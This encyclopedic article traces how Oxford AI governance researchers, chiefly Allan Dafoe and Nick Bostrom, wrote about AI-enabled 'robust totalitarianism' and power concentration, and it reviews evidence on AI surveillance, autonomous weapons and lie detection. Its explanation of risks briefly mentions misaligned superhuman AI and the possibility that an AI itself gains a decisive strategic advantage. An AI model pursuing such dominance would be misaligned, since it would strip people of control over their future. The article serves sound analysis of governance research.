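# Robust Totalitarianism and Power Concentration in Oxford AI Governance Writing, 2017–2021

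## The Oxford researchers, their texts and the terms they used

Robust totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that artificial intelligence (AI) makes easier to establish and harder to remove. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the University of Oxford, introduced the term in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for a field that barely existed at the time. Between 2016 and 2021, he and a handful of colleagues wrote several other texts on how advanced AI might let a few people dominate everyone else. They did not always mean the same thing by such domination, and in places they thought concentrated power might be useful.

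These researchers wrote about domination by means of AI, but there was little follow-up. The entry on totalitarianism on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, cites Dafoe's agenda for the danger, but its contributors add that no detailed analysis of AI's effect on the risk exists. Their footnotes run to 2022, four years after the agenda came out.

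### One institute, then two

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but also included computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. In a closing statement, the institute described its subject as "big-picture questions for human civilization". AI became the best known of these after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In *AI*, a case study for the national research assessment, the university reported that the book had sold more than 250,000 copies.

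Work on the politics of AI grew out of two research groups. Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center began in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funded the Oxford group, describes it as the forerunner of the later governance programme. The Global Politics of AI Research Group started in 2016 at Yale, where Dafoe taught. The two strands came together in Oxford in 2017. In its update for the last quarter of that year, the Future of Humanity Institute announced a Governance of AI Program co-directed by Bostrom and Dafoe.

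The program became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, according to GovAI's history page, which names Dafoe as founder. The change was mostly in name and ambition. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe listed five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and said the new name was meant to signal growth. The institute that housed GovAI had just won £13.3 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker.

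GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both posts. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, its status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment, so it chose to become independent. GovAI also wanted less administration, and most of its members already worked elsewhere. One commenter under the announcement saw a conflict of interest in having a DeepMind employee help lead a body that studies the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied with a promise of a mixed board and recusals, but had not yet settled the details.

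GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit in the same Oxford building as its former host, with Dafoe as president and Ben Garfinkel as acting director. GovAI reported in January 2022 that it had raised $3.8 million for the coming years.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough gives the same date in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a journalist's history. GovAI still operates under Garfinkel's leadership and now concentrates on the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security.

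### The authors

Five people wrote the texts that matter most, in various combinations.

- Nick Bostrom founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and much of the vocabulary explained below is his.
- Allan Dafoe studied the causes of war at Yale before he moved to Oxford, founded GovAI and then went to DeepMind.
- Carrick Flynn appears in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* as a research project manager; he also helped Dafoe form the Yale group, as the Future of Humanity Institute noted in another update.
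- Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, a research fellow at Georgetown University and a GovAI affiliate when he wrote with Dafoe in 2019.
- Ben Garfinkel was a founding member of the Yale group, became a research fellow at Oxford in October 2018 and later published an essay with the title *Is Democracy a Fad?*

### The texts in order

One paper in this list has had three titles, which makes it easy to count it more than once.

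- December 2016: Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, a working paper, asked which policy considerations deserve extra weight if machines far more capable than humans are on the way.
- July 2017: Dafoe finished the first draft of the research agenda.
- 2018: a revised version of the working paper came out. This is Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), version 4.3. An intermediate title, *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, was still in GovAI's annual report for that year.
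- 27 August 2018: Dafoe released version 1.0 of the agenda, with robust totalitarianism as one of four sources of catastrophic risk.
- 11 February 2019: Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, proposed a division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure.
- 2020: the policy paper became a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume from Oxford University Press.
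- 2020: Dafoe wrote an essay for effective altruists on why AI governance matters and how research in it can have an effect.

Dafoe was drafting the agenda while he and his co-authors were still revising the policy paper, so the group can't have started with superintelligence and then moved on to dictatorship. The two texts had different purposes and are less closely linked than their shared authorship suggests. In the agenda's introduction, Dafoe cites the policy paper for the benefits AI could bring, but not when he mentions robust totalitarianism.

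Neither text is a forecast, so an outcome's appearance in one is weak evidence that the writers expected it. Dafoe warned in the agenda's preface that his attention to extreme risks did not necessarily mean he thought them probable. Bostrom and colleagues went further and treated the arrival of superintelligence this century as an assumption, which a sceptical reader could take as an intellectual exercise.

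They also wrote for the field of AI governance. Dafoe distinguished this field, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build it. A dictator's use of AI falls mainly under governance.

### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

Authoritarian and totalitarian governments differ in how much of people's lives they try to control. An authoritarian government wants a monopoly of political power. It jails opponents, rigs elections and censors newspapers, but it can often tolerate citizens who keep out of politics. Spain in Franco's later years is a common example. A totalitarian government wants control over nearly all of public and private life, including what people teach their children and whom they trust. Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany are the standard cases, though neither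 achieved such complete control.

Dafoe used both "authoritarianism" and "totalitarianism". The abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford in January 2018, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), lists "reinforced authoritarianism" among the dangers. Seven months later, the agenda's abstract had nearly the same list, but with "reinforced totalitarianism" instead. It is hard to know how much he meant by the change, but totalitarianism is a more extreme danger, since a great many governments are authoritarian and very few have ever come close to being totalitarian.

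### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability in nearly all fields. Bostrom and colleagues imagined cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might design better ones, which would design still better ones, in a runaway process called an "intelligence explosion". Growth rates might then rise by several orders of magnitude.

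In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe considered what would happen if scientific progress in AI stopped at once and people only gathered more data, built more sensors and added computing power. He thought extreme risks could still follow, including universal surveillance and robotic repression.

### Alignment, and why obedience is not enough

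Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals intended by its designers or its principals, meaning whoever the system acts for. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe drew on the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain the problem. The fear is that engineers will specify a goal wrongly and the system will optimise very hard for the wrong thing, not that machines will wake up one day and decide to get rid of people.

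Better alignment, in the sense of more faithful obedience, would not stop a president from using AI to stay in office after losing an election, and would make that president more secure. If the president ordered the army to clear a crowd from the square outside the palace, the soldiers might refuse. Dafoe pointed out in the 2018 interview that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens. Armed robots, with no human between them and the president in the chain of command, would carry out the order exactly as the president meant it, without any malfunction. Citizens would then lose what Dafoe called the "protection of human decency".

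In the agenda, Dafoe used "aligned" in a broader sense when he wrote of systems "not fully aligned with human values". A robot that shared most people's values might well have refused to shoot. But much would still depend on who controlled the robot's design, because somebody has to choose its values, and a would-be dictator will not choose ones that lead it to refuse.

### Existential risk and lock-in

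An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers who prioritize such risks usually do so because of the size of the future. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe roughly calculated that a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years would amount to a billion billion years of human life, or 10,000 trillion lives of about a century each. On those numbers, even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing the future has great expected value. Dafoe told the audience not to take the figures too seriously and to treat them as an aid to thinking.

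Tyranny can fall under the second half of the definition. A dictatorship that murders millions and collapses after forty years is a catastrophe but leaves the long future open, while one that nobody can ever remove might close it off, even if most of its subjects survive. The word "robust" in Dafoe's phrase is important because the difference depends on how long the regime lasts.

Lock-in is the process by which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically irreversible. In one note in the policy paper, Bostrom and colleagues doubt that a powerful state could easily bargain for an arrangement that locks in existing hierarchies, because fast technological change can upset military power in ways that are hard to insure against. In another, they suggest that a more stable social order may become feasible later, so that decisions made near the transition could have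 predictable effects in the very long run. These views are compatible if the instability comes first and lock-in follows, in which case much depends on who holds power when the social order stabilizes.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Bostrom and colleagues use "concentration" to mean that income or influence becomes more unequally distributed. In the extreme case, one nation, organisation or person owns and controls everything. One way this could happen is through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, though the holder could in principle decline to use it. In some of their scenarios, the first developer of superintelligence gains such a lead. The holder might be a government, a company or the AI itself.

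"Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one able to "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy". The term describes how the world is organised, whereas "decisive strategic advantage" describes one actor's position in it. Being a singleton is also different from being totalitarian. North Korea comes close to total control at home but is not a singleton, because it cannot dictate to its neighbours. A democratic world government with secure authority would be a singleton, and could leave people's private lives alone. Bostrom and colleagues count the option of establishing a singleton among the possible defences against catastrophe.

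## Robust totalitarianism as one of four catastrophic risks

Dafoe wrote that advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and "ubiquitous physical sensors and digital footprints" could bring about robust totalitarianism. He added that power and control could then move away from publics and "towards elites and especially leaders", which would leave democracies vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation".

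Sensors, digital records and lie detectors show a government what people are doing and thinking, manipulation changes their minds, and armed machines replace soldiers who might refuse an order.

The phrase "elites and especially leaders" covers two shifts of power. Citizens lose influence to people with money or office, and those people lose influence to whoever is at the top. A totalitarian ruler needs both shifts, because most rulers depend on generals, police chiefs and party officials who might desert them, and a ruler who has silenced the public can still fall to a palace coup.

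Dafoe did not define backsliding, capture or consolidation. Political scientists use "backsliding" for the slow erosion of a democracy, often by people who won office lawfully, such as a president who packs the courts and later postpones an election. "Capture" suggests that one faction takes over government institutions, perhaps quickly. Dafoe made a similar distinction near the end of the agenda, where he wanted governing institutions to resist both "drift and hijacking". "Consolidation" is what a new ruler does afterwards to secure their position. A country whose dictator is consolidating power is no longer a democracy, so the word fits awkwardly in a sentence about the vulnerability of democracies and makes more sense as the last stage of a sequence.

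The first sentence concerns a kind of regime and the second concerns how democracies might turn into it, but neither covers countries that are already dictatorships. Dafoe also did not explain why failed democracies would become totalitarian, when they have usually become ordinary autocracies.

### The other three risks

Dafoe listed robust totalitarianism first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

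| Risk | How it could come about | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robust totalitarianism | Leaders use AI to watch, persuade and coerce a population | Democracies give way to totalitarian rule |
| Great-power war | AI creates first-strike advantages, power shifts or new destructive weapons, or speeds up a crisis beyond human control | War, possibly nuclear, whether deliberate or inadvertent |
| Misaligned superhuman AI | Developers build broadly superhuman systems that do not fully share human values, probably more often if they are racing | Human extinction or another permanent loss of value |
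| Value erosion from competition | Rivals repeatedly sacrifice what they care about in order to keep up with each other | A gradual loss of those values, even if the world avoids the other three risks |

Totalitarianism is the only one of these outcomes that somebody, namely a dictator, might actively want. A government that launches a preventive war would usually prefer its rival to disarm, and hardly any developer wants a machine that ignores instructions.

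Dafoe described all four risks as negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than those responsible for a development. The description fits a company that sells face-recognition cameras to a foreign police force and bears none of the consequences. It is less convincing for the dictator who controls the police, because economists normally use "externality" for a side effect, and the dictator intends to subjugate opponents.

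Dafoe's remedy has a similar weakness. He thought that the right institutions could radically reduce all four risks and perhaps eliminate them. An international body might set rules for two countries racing to build AI and check that they comply. But a would-be dictator aims to take over institutions, and a stronger institution may be more worth taking over. Dafoe saw at least part of this difficulty. When he discussed global bodies that might end an AI race, he asked what is known about building a government "robust against sliding into totalitarianism".

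### What the risk does and does not require

Robust totalitarianism does not require misaligned AI, since obedient AI would serve a dictator well. It does not require human-level AI either. In the agenda's section on politics, Dafoe wrote that political dynamics could pose catastrophic risks before human-level AI, giving great-power war and "oppressive totalitarianism" as examples. He suggested in a note that "super-surveillance AI" might be much easier to achieve than AI able to reason broadly across domains.

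Several of the necessary tools might therefore arrive early. To motivate the agenda, Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory that expects to gain superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. He listed lie detection first among these fields, then the mapping and manipulation of social networks. In an appendix on forecasting, he proposed surveillance and lie detection as capabilities to watch for. He did not give a probability for any of this.

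Dafoe also included "global tyranny" among the vulnerabilities that superintelligence, and advanced AI more generally, might create. He did not say whether this was robust totalitarianism on a larger scale.

The risk seems to require time, because a government needs years to install cameras, connect its databases and work out how to use them against opponents. Dafoe said that questions about domestic politics generally matter less if general AI arrives within about ten years. If superintelligence came before a government had built such a system, the more urgent question would be who controls the superintelligence.

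It also requires the technology to favour rulers, which Dafoe treated as unsettled. Elsewhere in the agenda he asked whether particular kinds of AI would favour authoritarianism or democracy, and whether developers could choose which. The two-sentence statement describes one possible answer.

### A departure from the case for alignment

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019), who was at Dafoe's own programme, pointed out how far such arguments had moved from the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that the alignment problem, combined with a sudden jump in what AI can do, made an existential catastrophe likely. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had since dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but still saw the alignment problem as the source of the danger. Others had proposed risks unrelated to alignment.

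Adamczewski gave robust totalitarianism a section in the full essay. But in his summary he listed only misuse, great-power war and value erosion as examples of risks unrelated to alignment, so he probably regarded an AI-assisted dictatorship as a kind of misuse. He thought the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the older ones. He also wrote that these risks were "rarely existential in scale".

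Adamczewski wrote the essay in February 2019, about six months after Dafoe released the agenda. He thanked Flynn and Zwetsloot for their help and credited Garfinkel with many of the ideas. He was starting a new job and did not expect to have time to fix the essay's "significant flaws", so he published it in May with a warning about them.

A commenter discussing *A shift in arguments for AI risk* on the forum LessWrong listed robust totalitarian regimes separately, but found it unclear why this danger, or the others unrelated to alignment, should be specific to AI and not apply to any important technology. The objection has some force for sensors and digital records. Secret police kept card indexes and tapped telephones long before computers could recognise a face, so the difference may be one of cost and scale. The objection has less force for autonomous weapons, because earlier weapons made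 soldiers deadlier but did not let a ruler do without them.

Another commenter doubted that the arguments were new. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and perhaps the community worried about AI had come to include more of them. If so, Adamczewski had found a change in who took part in the discussion as well as in what people believed.

### What "robust" could mean

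Adamczewski's doubt about scale is hard to settle, because the answer depends on how long a regime lasts and Dafoe never defined "robust". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in a later problem profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, that totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession plans. A robust regime might be one that its own people cannot overthrow, one that foreign armies cannot defeat, or one that nothing ever removes.

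Dafoe's text best supports reading robust totalitarianism as a regime that is hard to overthrow from within. He came closest to defining it when he asked whether surveillance, persuasion and robotics would make totalitarian systems "more capable and resilient". He later wrote that AI may let a willing state monitor and disrupt groups that work against it. A government could use all the technologies in his original statement on its own population, and he described the resulting change as a loss of power by the public.

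There is much less support for the idea that such a regime would be hard to defeat from outside. Dafoe discussed military advantage as a matter of international security and did not connect it with the survival of totalitarian governments, although autonomous weapons can also fight foreign armies and "more capable" might include military strength. Control at home would not be enough to keep a regime in power. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, where internal resistance had failed.

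Permanence is the part of robust totalitarianism with the least support in Dafoe's statement of the risk. He wrote of "permanent loss in value" in connection with misaligned AI, but did not say that totalitarianism would be permanent. He also called totalitarianism, war and misalignment "acute" risks, which sounds more like a crisis than an endless regime. But he said that research on forms of government matters for extreme stakes partly because it bears on long-term trends in regime type. He was clearly concerned with the long term, though a long-term trend can still reverse. A later report, *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, refers to "robust and universally stable totalitarianism", where "universally stable" would be redundant if "robust" already implied that nothing could dislodge the regime.

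The economist Bryan Caplan had already considered how long such rule might last in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a preview for Econlib (2005), he asked whether past regimes were short-lived inherently or by accident, and said the great dangers were movement towards world government and technology that eases succession. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more at 5%, and warned on Econlib (2008) that fear of other catastrophes might lead people to create such a government.

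Dafoe did not discuss succession in his section on forms of government, which is a serious omission if "robust" means permanent. Cameras and armed robots may protect a dictator from a crowd, but someone else will control them after the dictator dies. That successor might relax the regime, as happened in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao. A dictator could perhaps use lie detection to choose a loyal heir, but the heir might still act differently once the dictator is dead.

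### How much room the risk received

Dafoe cited no source for his statement on robust totalitarianism. He also cited none for great-power war in the same list, though he referred to several works on nuclear weapons two pages later. For misaligned AI, he cited three works in a note, one of them a chapter in the volume that also contains Caplan's essay. In a note at the end of the list, he thanked Daniel Dewey, an AI risk researcher, for "this clear statement of the risks", so some of the wording may not be Dafoe's own.

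The section on forms of government, where Dafoe discusses the political effects of surveillance and repression, fills less than three of the agenda's 53 pages. AI safety has about eight pages and international security about six. Value erosion has no section of its own, so totalitarianism is not the most neglected of the four risks.

Only part of those three pages is about dictatorship. Dafoe gives inequality two sentences, recommending a review of the existing literature. Surveillance gets one paragraph, much of it on possible benefits, and repression and persuasion share another. The longest part is about how AI might help citizens, for instance by informing them about politics or helping them form coalitions. The word "totalitarian" does not appear in the section, although Dafoe refers readers to the section when he asks elsewhere how to keep a government from sliding into totalitarianism.

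The section has two notes. One gives references on a possible remedy, cryptographic methods that might let the authorities look for evidence of crime without seeing everyone's data, and the other thanks a colleague. Dafoe gave no references on how dictatorships survive or fall.

The amount of space Dafoe gave robust totalitarianism is a poor measure of how much he cared about it. He warned in the preface that some sentences summarised a large body of thought and that he might give too little detail on topics beyond his expertise. He told readers who wanted more to follow the references, but there were almost none for robust totalitarianism. Dafoe knew that political science could have supplied plenty, and he urged the field to learn from political scientists and recruit them rather than try to "reinvent good governance".

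### Changes of wording from 2018 to the Handbook

Dafoe changed his terms several times, and the size of the danger he described changed with them. In the January 2018 abstract from CISAC, he attributed "reinforced authoritarianism" and the other challenges on his list to "existing and soon-to-exist capabilities". Researchers could begin to test such a claim almost immediately, for example by studying whether authoritarian governments that buy advanced surveillance systems face fewer protests or stay in power longer.

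In the agenda's abstract that August, Dafoe switched to "reinforced totalitarianism" and no longer tied the danger to existing or near-term capabilities. "Totalitarianism" was a stronger word that fit better beside nuclear war and human extinction, but it left researchers with very few cases to study.

According to Caplan, totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to remake human behaviour. The technologies Dafoe describes would help any ruler stay in power, but they don't explain why a secure dictator would also want to control private life.

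"Reinforced" and "robust" also differ in which regimes they cover. Only an existing government can be reinforced, so the abstract refers to present-day regimes. "Robust" can also describe a regime that replaces a democracy in the future, as in the case Dafoe described in the body of the agenda. It covers more scenarios but, unlike "reinforced", doesn't imply a comparison with a known starting point.

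In his 2020 essay for effective altruists, Dafoe presented "(global) robust totalitarianism" as the extreme end of a broader process in which winner-take-all markets, the displacement of workers, and authoritarian surveillance and control might make the world more unequal and less democratic. He added that such processes could lead to "permanent lock-in of bad values"; the 2018 statement had not mentioned permanence. He also suggested that these processes might make governments less competent, and so worse at handling other existential risks.

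The essay was less definite in other respects. Dafoe put "global" in brackets, so it is unclear whether a robust regime in one country would count. He no longer listed lie detection or autonomous weapons in the passage. It was also harder to tell which research would address totalitarianism specifically, because it was now the end point of a process that included job losses and market concentration.

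In his opening chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which cites work from as late as 2022, Dafoe renamed the risk "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism", after the broader process. He argued that falling demand for labour could weaken the relative equality on which democracy rests, while online communication could make societies more polarised and easier to manipulate. The resulting shocks might "give rise to radical alternatives".

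Unlike the agenda's statement, this version gives a reason why a country might turn to extreme rule. People who have lost their work and no longer trust the news may support a movement they would once have rejected. Dafoe cited recent research by economists and political scientists for the links between labour markets, communication and democracy.

Only one sentence is now about totalitarianism itself, and it comes at the end without a citation. Dafoe named the same technologies as in 2018 and said they could make totalitarianism "more robust". The comparative is an improvement because it makes robustness a matter of degree and does not require anyone to imagine an invincible state. But he no longer mentioned backsliding, capture, consolidation or the shift of power towards leaders in the passage.

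Dafoe discusses the control of powerful people more directly in his account of alignment than in his account of authoritarianism. In the Handbook chapter, he widened the risk from misaligned AI into "the problems of control, alignment, and political order". He compared the problem of controlling AI with the older problem of controlling corporations, armies and political parties, which societies have never fully solved. His examples of failure include military coups and unaccountable political systems. He expects the two problems to compound each other as AI makes certain groups more powerful.

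## How AI was expected to shift power from citizens to rulers

In section 4.1 of the agenda, Dafoe named six factors that help determine how liberal and democratic a government is: who controls wealth, and which technologies exist for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Changes in the first four would mostly favour people who already have power, while personal advisors and tools for collective action might help everyone else.

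He didn't weigh the factors against each other, and they are hard to separate. A government that can find protest organisers in advance needs fewer soldiers, and a chatbot that informs voters can also mislead them. He thought the balance of power between citizens and rulers mattered beyond each country's borders, partly because it would shape the American and Chinese governments, which will greatly influence what happens with AI.

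### Wealth

Governments usually get much of their money from taxing people's work. Workers can pressure a government by striking, and they can use their wages to support newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties. Dafoe expected AI to reduce labour's share of national income, and human-level AI to make it very small. Ownership of capital is more unequal than the ability to earn a wage, so a few owners would gain at most people's expense.

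The ruler may not be one of those owners. Rich people who don't depend on the state can fund a ruler's opponents or buy control over the ruler. Growing inequality could therefore strengthen elites without strengthening a dictator.

Taxes and redistribution could block the effect, though Dafoe worried that countries would compete to keep taxes on capital low. The public might demand redistribution anyway. In surveys he cited from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, people whose jobs were easier to automate supported redistribution more strongly. He also cited work on 15 European democracies that linked exposure to automation with support for nationalist and radical-right parties. Job losses could therefore increase support for redistribution or help a strongman win an election.

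### Armed machines and the consent of officers

Dafoe described the danger of weapons that can't refuse a ruler's order. How much a ruler gains from such weapons depends partly on how many people had to agree before the ruler had them. Suppose a president orders the army to fire on protesters, and the order has to pass through ten officers, any of whom can stop it. If each has a 20% chance of refusing and decides independently, the order gets through about 11% of the time.

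The president then buys armed drones that need two people, a commander to authorise the attack and a technician to keep the system running. If these two are as likely to refuse as the officers were, the attack goes ahead 64% of the time. If the president can launch the drones alone, the attack doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

Real officers watch each other. An officer who expects the others to refuse has a good reason to refuse too, because it is dangerous to have fired on a crowd for a government that falls the next day. In the extreme case where everyone copies the first person to decide, the order gets through 80% of the time whether it depends on ten officers or two operators. Cutting the number of people therefore helps the president most when they would have decided separately, while removing the last person helps in every case.

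Citizens could also lose most of their influence without the drones ever being fired. A president who isn't sure the army will obey may make concessions instead of risking a mutiny, and people are more willing to join a protest if they doubt that soldiers will shoot. Once the president has reliable drones, he or she may stop making concessions, and people may stop protesting.

Some obstacles would remain. The operators could refuse, although a president can vet two people far more carefully than an army. Engineers could sabotage the drones, or a foreign manufacturer could withhold spare parts and software updates. A general strike could still bring down the government, because drones can clear a square but can't make people go to work, unless machines could also do their jobs. The president would also face a new threat from whoever controls the command system. Later researchers extended this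 concern to insiders at AI companies.

### The ruler's supporters

Bostrom and colleagues made a similar argument about superintelligence, describing several ways it might concentrate wealth and power. One was that automated security and surveillance could make it easier for a regime to last "without support from wider elites or the public". The regime's members could then take more of the country's output and control citizens' behaviour in finer detail. Bostrom and colleagues claimed only that extreme concentration was more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times.

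For this point they cited the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, who argued in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that every ruler depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support is essential for staying in office, drawn from a larger pool of possible supporters. A democratic leader's coalition may contain millions of voters, too many to bribe one by one, so the leader does better to provide roads, courts and other things everybody can use. A dictator who needs only a few hundred generals and officials can pay them with money and contracts and neglect the rest of the country.

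Members of a ruling coalition tend to be more loyal when the coalition is small relative to the pool it is drawn from. Suppose a dictator needs 1,000 supporters and could find them among 100,000 people. A general who helps a rival take power can't be sure of a place afterwards, because the rival also needs only 1,000 people. If the rival chooses at random, the general's chance is 1 in 100. The general may therefore be wiser to stay with the dictator, even for less money than the rival promises.

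If automated security cuts the number of essential supporters from 1,000 to 100, the dictator has 900 fewer people to pay, and a defector's chance of a place under the rival falls to 1 in 1,000. The remaining supporters therefore have more to lose by changing sides. The theory fits Bostrom and colleagues' claim, provided that machines can do the work of the other 900.

It also depends on the supporters being easy to replace. The few engineers who understand the security system may be very hard to replace, so each could demand a great deal. Automation might leave the dictator with a dozen supporters who each demand far more than the thousand they replaced. Whether that makes the regime safer depends on how many people can run the system, which we can't work out from the theory.

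### Surveillance and protest

Dafoe expected people to reveal their behaviour, intentions and friendships by searching the web, sending emails, carrying phones and walking past cameras. Power would shift to whoever could use this information, often a government, because governments can combine many sources and also arrest people. In slides for machine-learning researchers, Dafoe had listed mass surveillance, "intimate profiling", tailored persuasion and repression among the extreme challenges from near-term AI, so it is fair to test these expectations against AI that already exists.

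The most careful early test, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), studied whether police purchases of facial-recognition AI reduced unrest in China. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts, according to MIT News. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. A police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

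The economists found that when unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between places could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Some weather makes protests more likely, and neither police nor protesters control it. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favoured protests led to less unrest in places where police had already accumulated more AI.

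An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI together with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no difference, which counts against the possibility that places with more AI simply had better local governments.

The result is good evidence that facial recognition helps the police suppress local protest, but the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions the economists report, and only at the looser 10% level in the others. The result for AI with cameras is stronger. The police also decided how much AI to buy, so the weather was the only part of the design that nobody chose. Beraja and colleagues warned against concluding that AI is the main reason for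 China's political stability.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that desk officers made up a larger share of the new recruits. This lends some support to the idea that machines reduce a ruler's need for people. But the machines replaced officers on patrol, and people still had to make the arrests, so the finding doesn't show that a ruler could have an army without soldiers.

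The purchases also helped the technology develop. Two years after a firm's first police contract from an area with high unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its own citizens may therefore make better tools available to other governments.

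Protest in China has nevertheless continued. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) pointed out that recorded incidents of dissent had kept rising as surveillance spread. In 2022, people across the country protested against covid lockdowns, and some openly criticised the national leadership. People are still angry about unpaid wages and polluted water even when censors delete their complaints.

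Both findings can be true, because AI may prevent some protests while other causes push the total up. A count of protests can't show how many there would have been without the cameras. But the rising count shows that surveillance on China's scale does not yet give a government complete control.

Carrozza and colleagues also stressed how much China relies on neighbourhood committees and local party officials, who watched citizens long before smart cameras existed. They thought AI might therefore make more difference in half-democratic countries that never built such a network and can now buy a ready-made surveillance system. Dafoe had a similar fear for democracies, though the countries most at risk may be those whose democracy is already weak.

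Many governments are buying AI surveillance. A March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on it, including over $470 million by Nigeria, according to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). This spending is evidence of demand but not of whether the systems work, since a government may pay for cameras that nobody maintains.

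In a democracy, courts can still hinder AI surveillance. During mass youth protests in India over leaked exam papers, police scanned crowds from vans with 360-degree cameras and facial recognition. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* reported that activists were contesting the practice in two court cases, one before the Delhi High Court. A dictator who has already packed the courts faces no such obstacle, so it may matter a good deal whether a country acquires the cameras before or after it loses its institutions.

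Surveillance systems' mistakes protect citizens less than they may seem to. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), an exploratory case study, cites reports on China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and looks for behaviour that might suggest instability. According to the study, the authorities have sometimes intervened based on uncertain, probabilistic results. A government that doesn't mind detaining innocent people can use an inaccurate system, and people who can't predict what will attract attention may avoid politics altogether.

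Censorship is not a separate factor among the six. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein (2019) treated it as a separate technique alongside surveillance, disinformation and cyber attacks, and described AI as one part of a larger system of digital repression. The omission matters because a government that can delete a call to protest within minutes may not need to identify everyone who would have joined.

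### Lie detection

A reliable lie detector would be especially useful against officials who might be planning a coup. Research so far offers little evidence that AI can provide one.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies in written or transcribed statements. Across 3,653 models and 97 datasets, average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Older methods in which people code statements by hand reach about 70%. Large language models had not improved accuracy.

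Even 74% accuracy would be a poor basis for a purge. Suppose a dictator tests 10,000 officials, 100 of whom are plotting, with a detector that is right 74% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers. It flags 74 plotters and 2,574 loyal officials, and misses the other 26 plotters. Fewer than 3 in every 100 people it flags are guilty. A dictator who dismissed everyone it flagged would lose about a quarter of the loyal officials and might create new plotters.

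The real figure could be lower still. Accuracy dropped when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one used for training, as a police force would have to do. Only about 12% of the reports used statements whose truth somebody could fully check. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), a study of whether AI can spot lies, mentions earlier work with nearly 80% accuracy on real trials but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Loconte and colleagues noted that researchers who use trial transcripts often infer who lied from the judges' decisions, so a model might learn to predict verdicts rather than detect lies.

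Dafoe also had video and audio in mind, and a government could add phone records and bank transfers, so a limit on what text alone can reveal doesn't establish what a system with more kinds of data could do. He wrote that lie detection might encourage sincerity in politics "if effective and trusted", but that it might encourage self-delusion instead, since people who believe their own falsehoods would pass the test.

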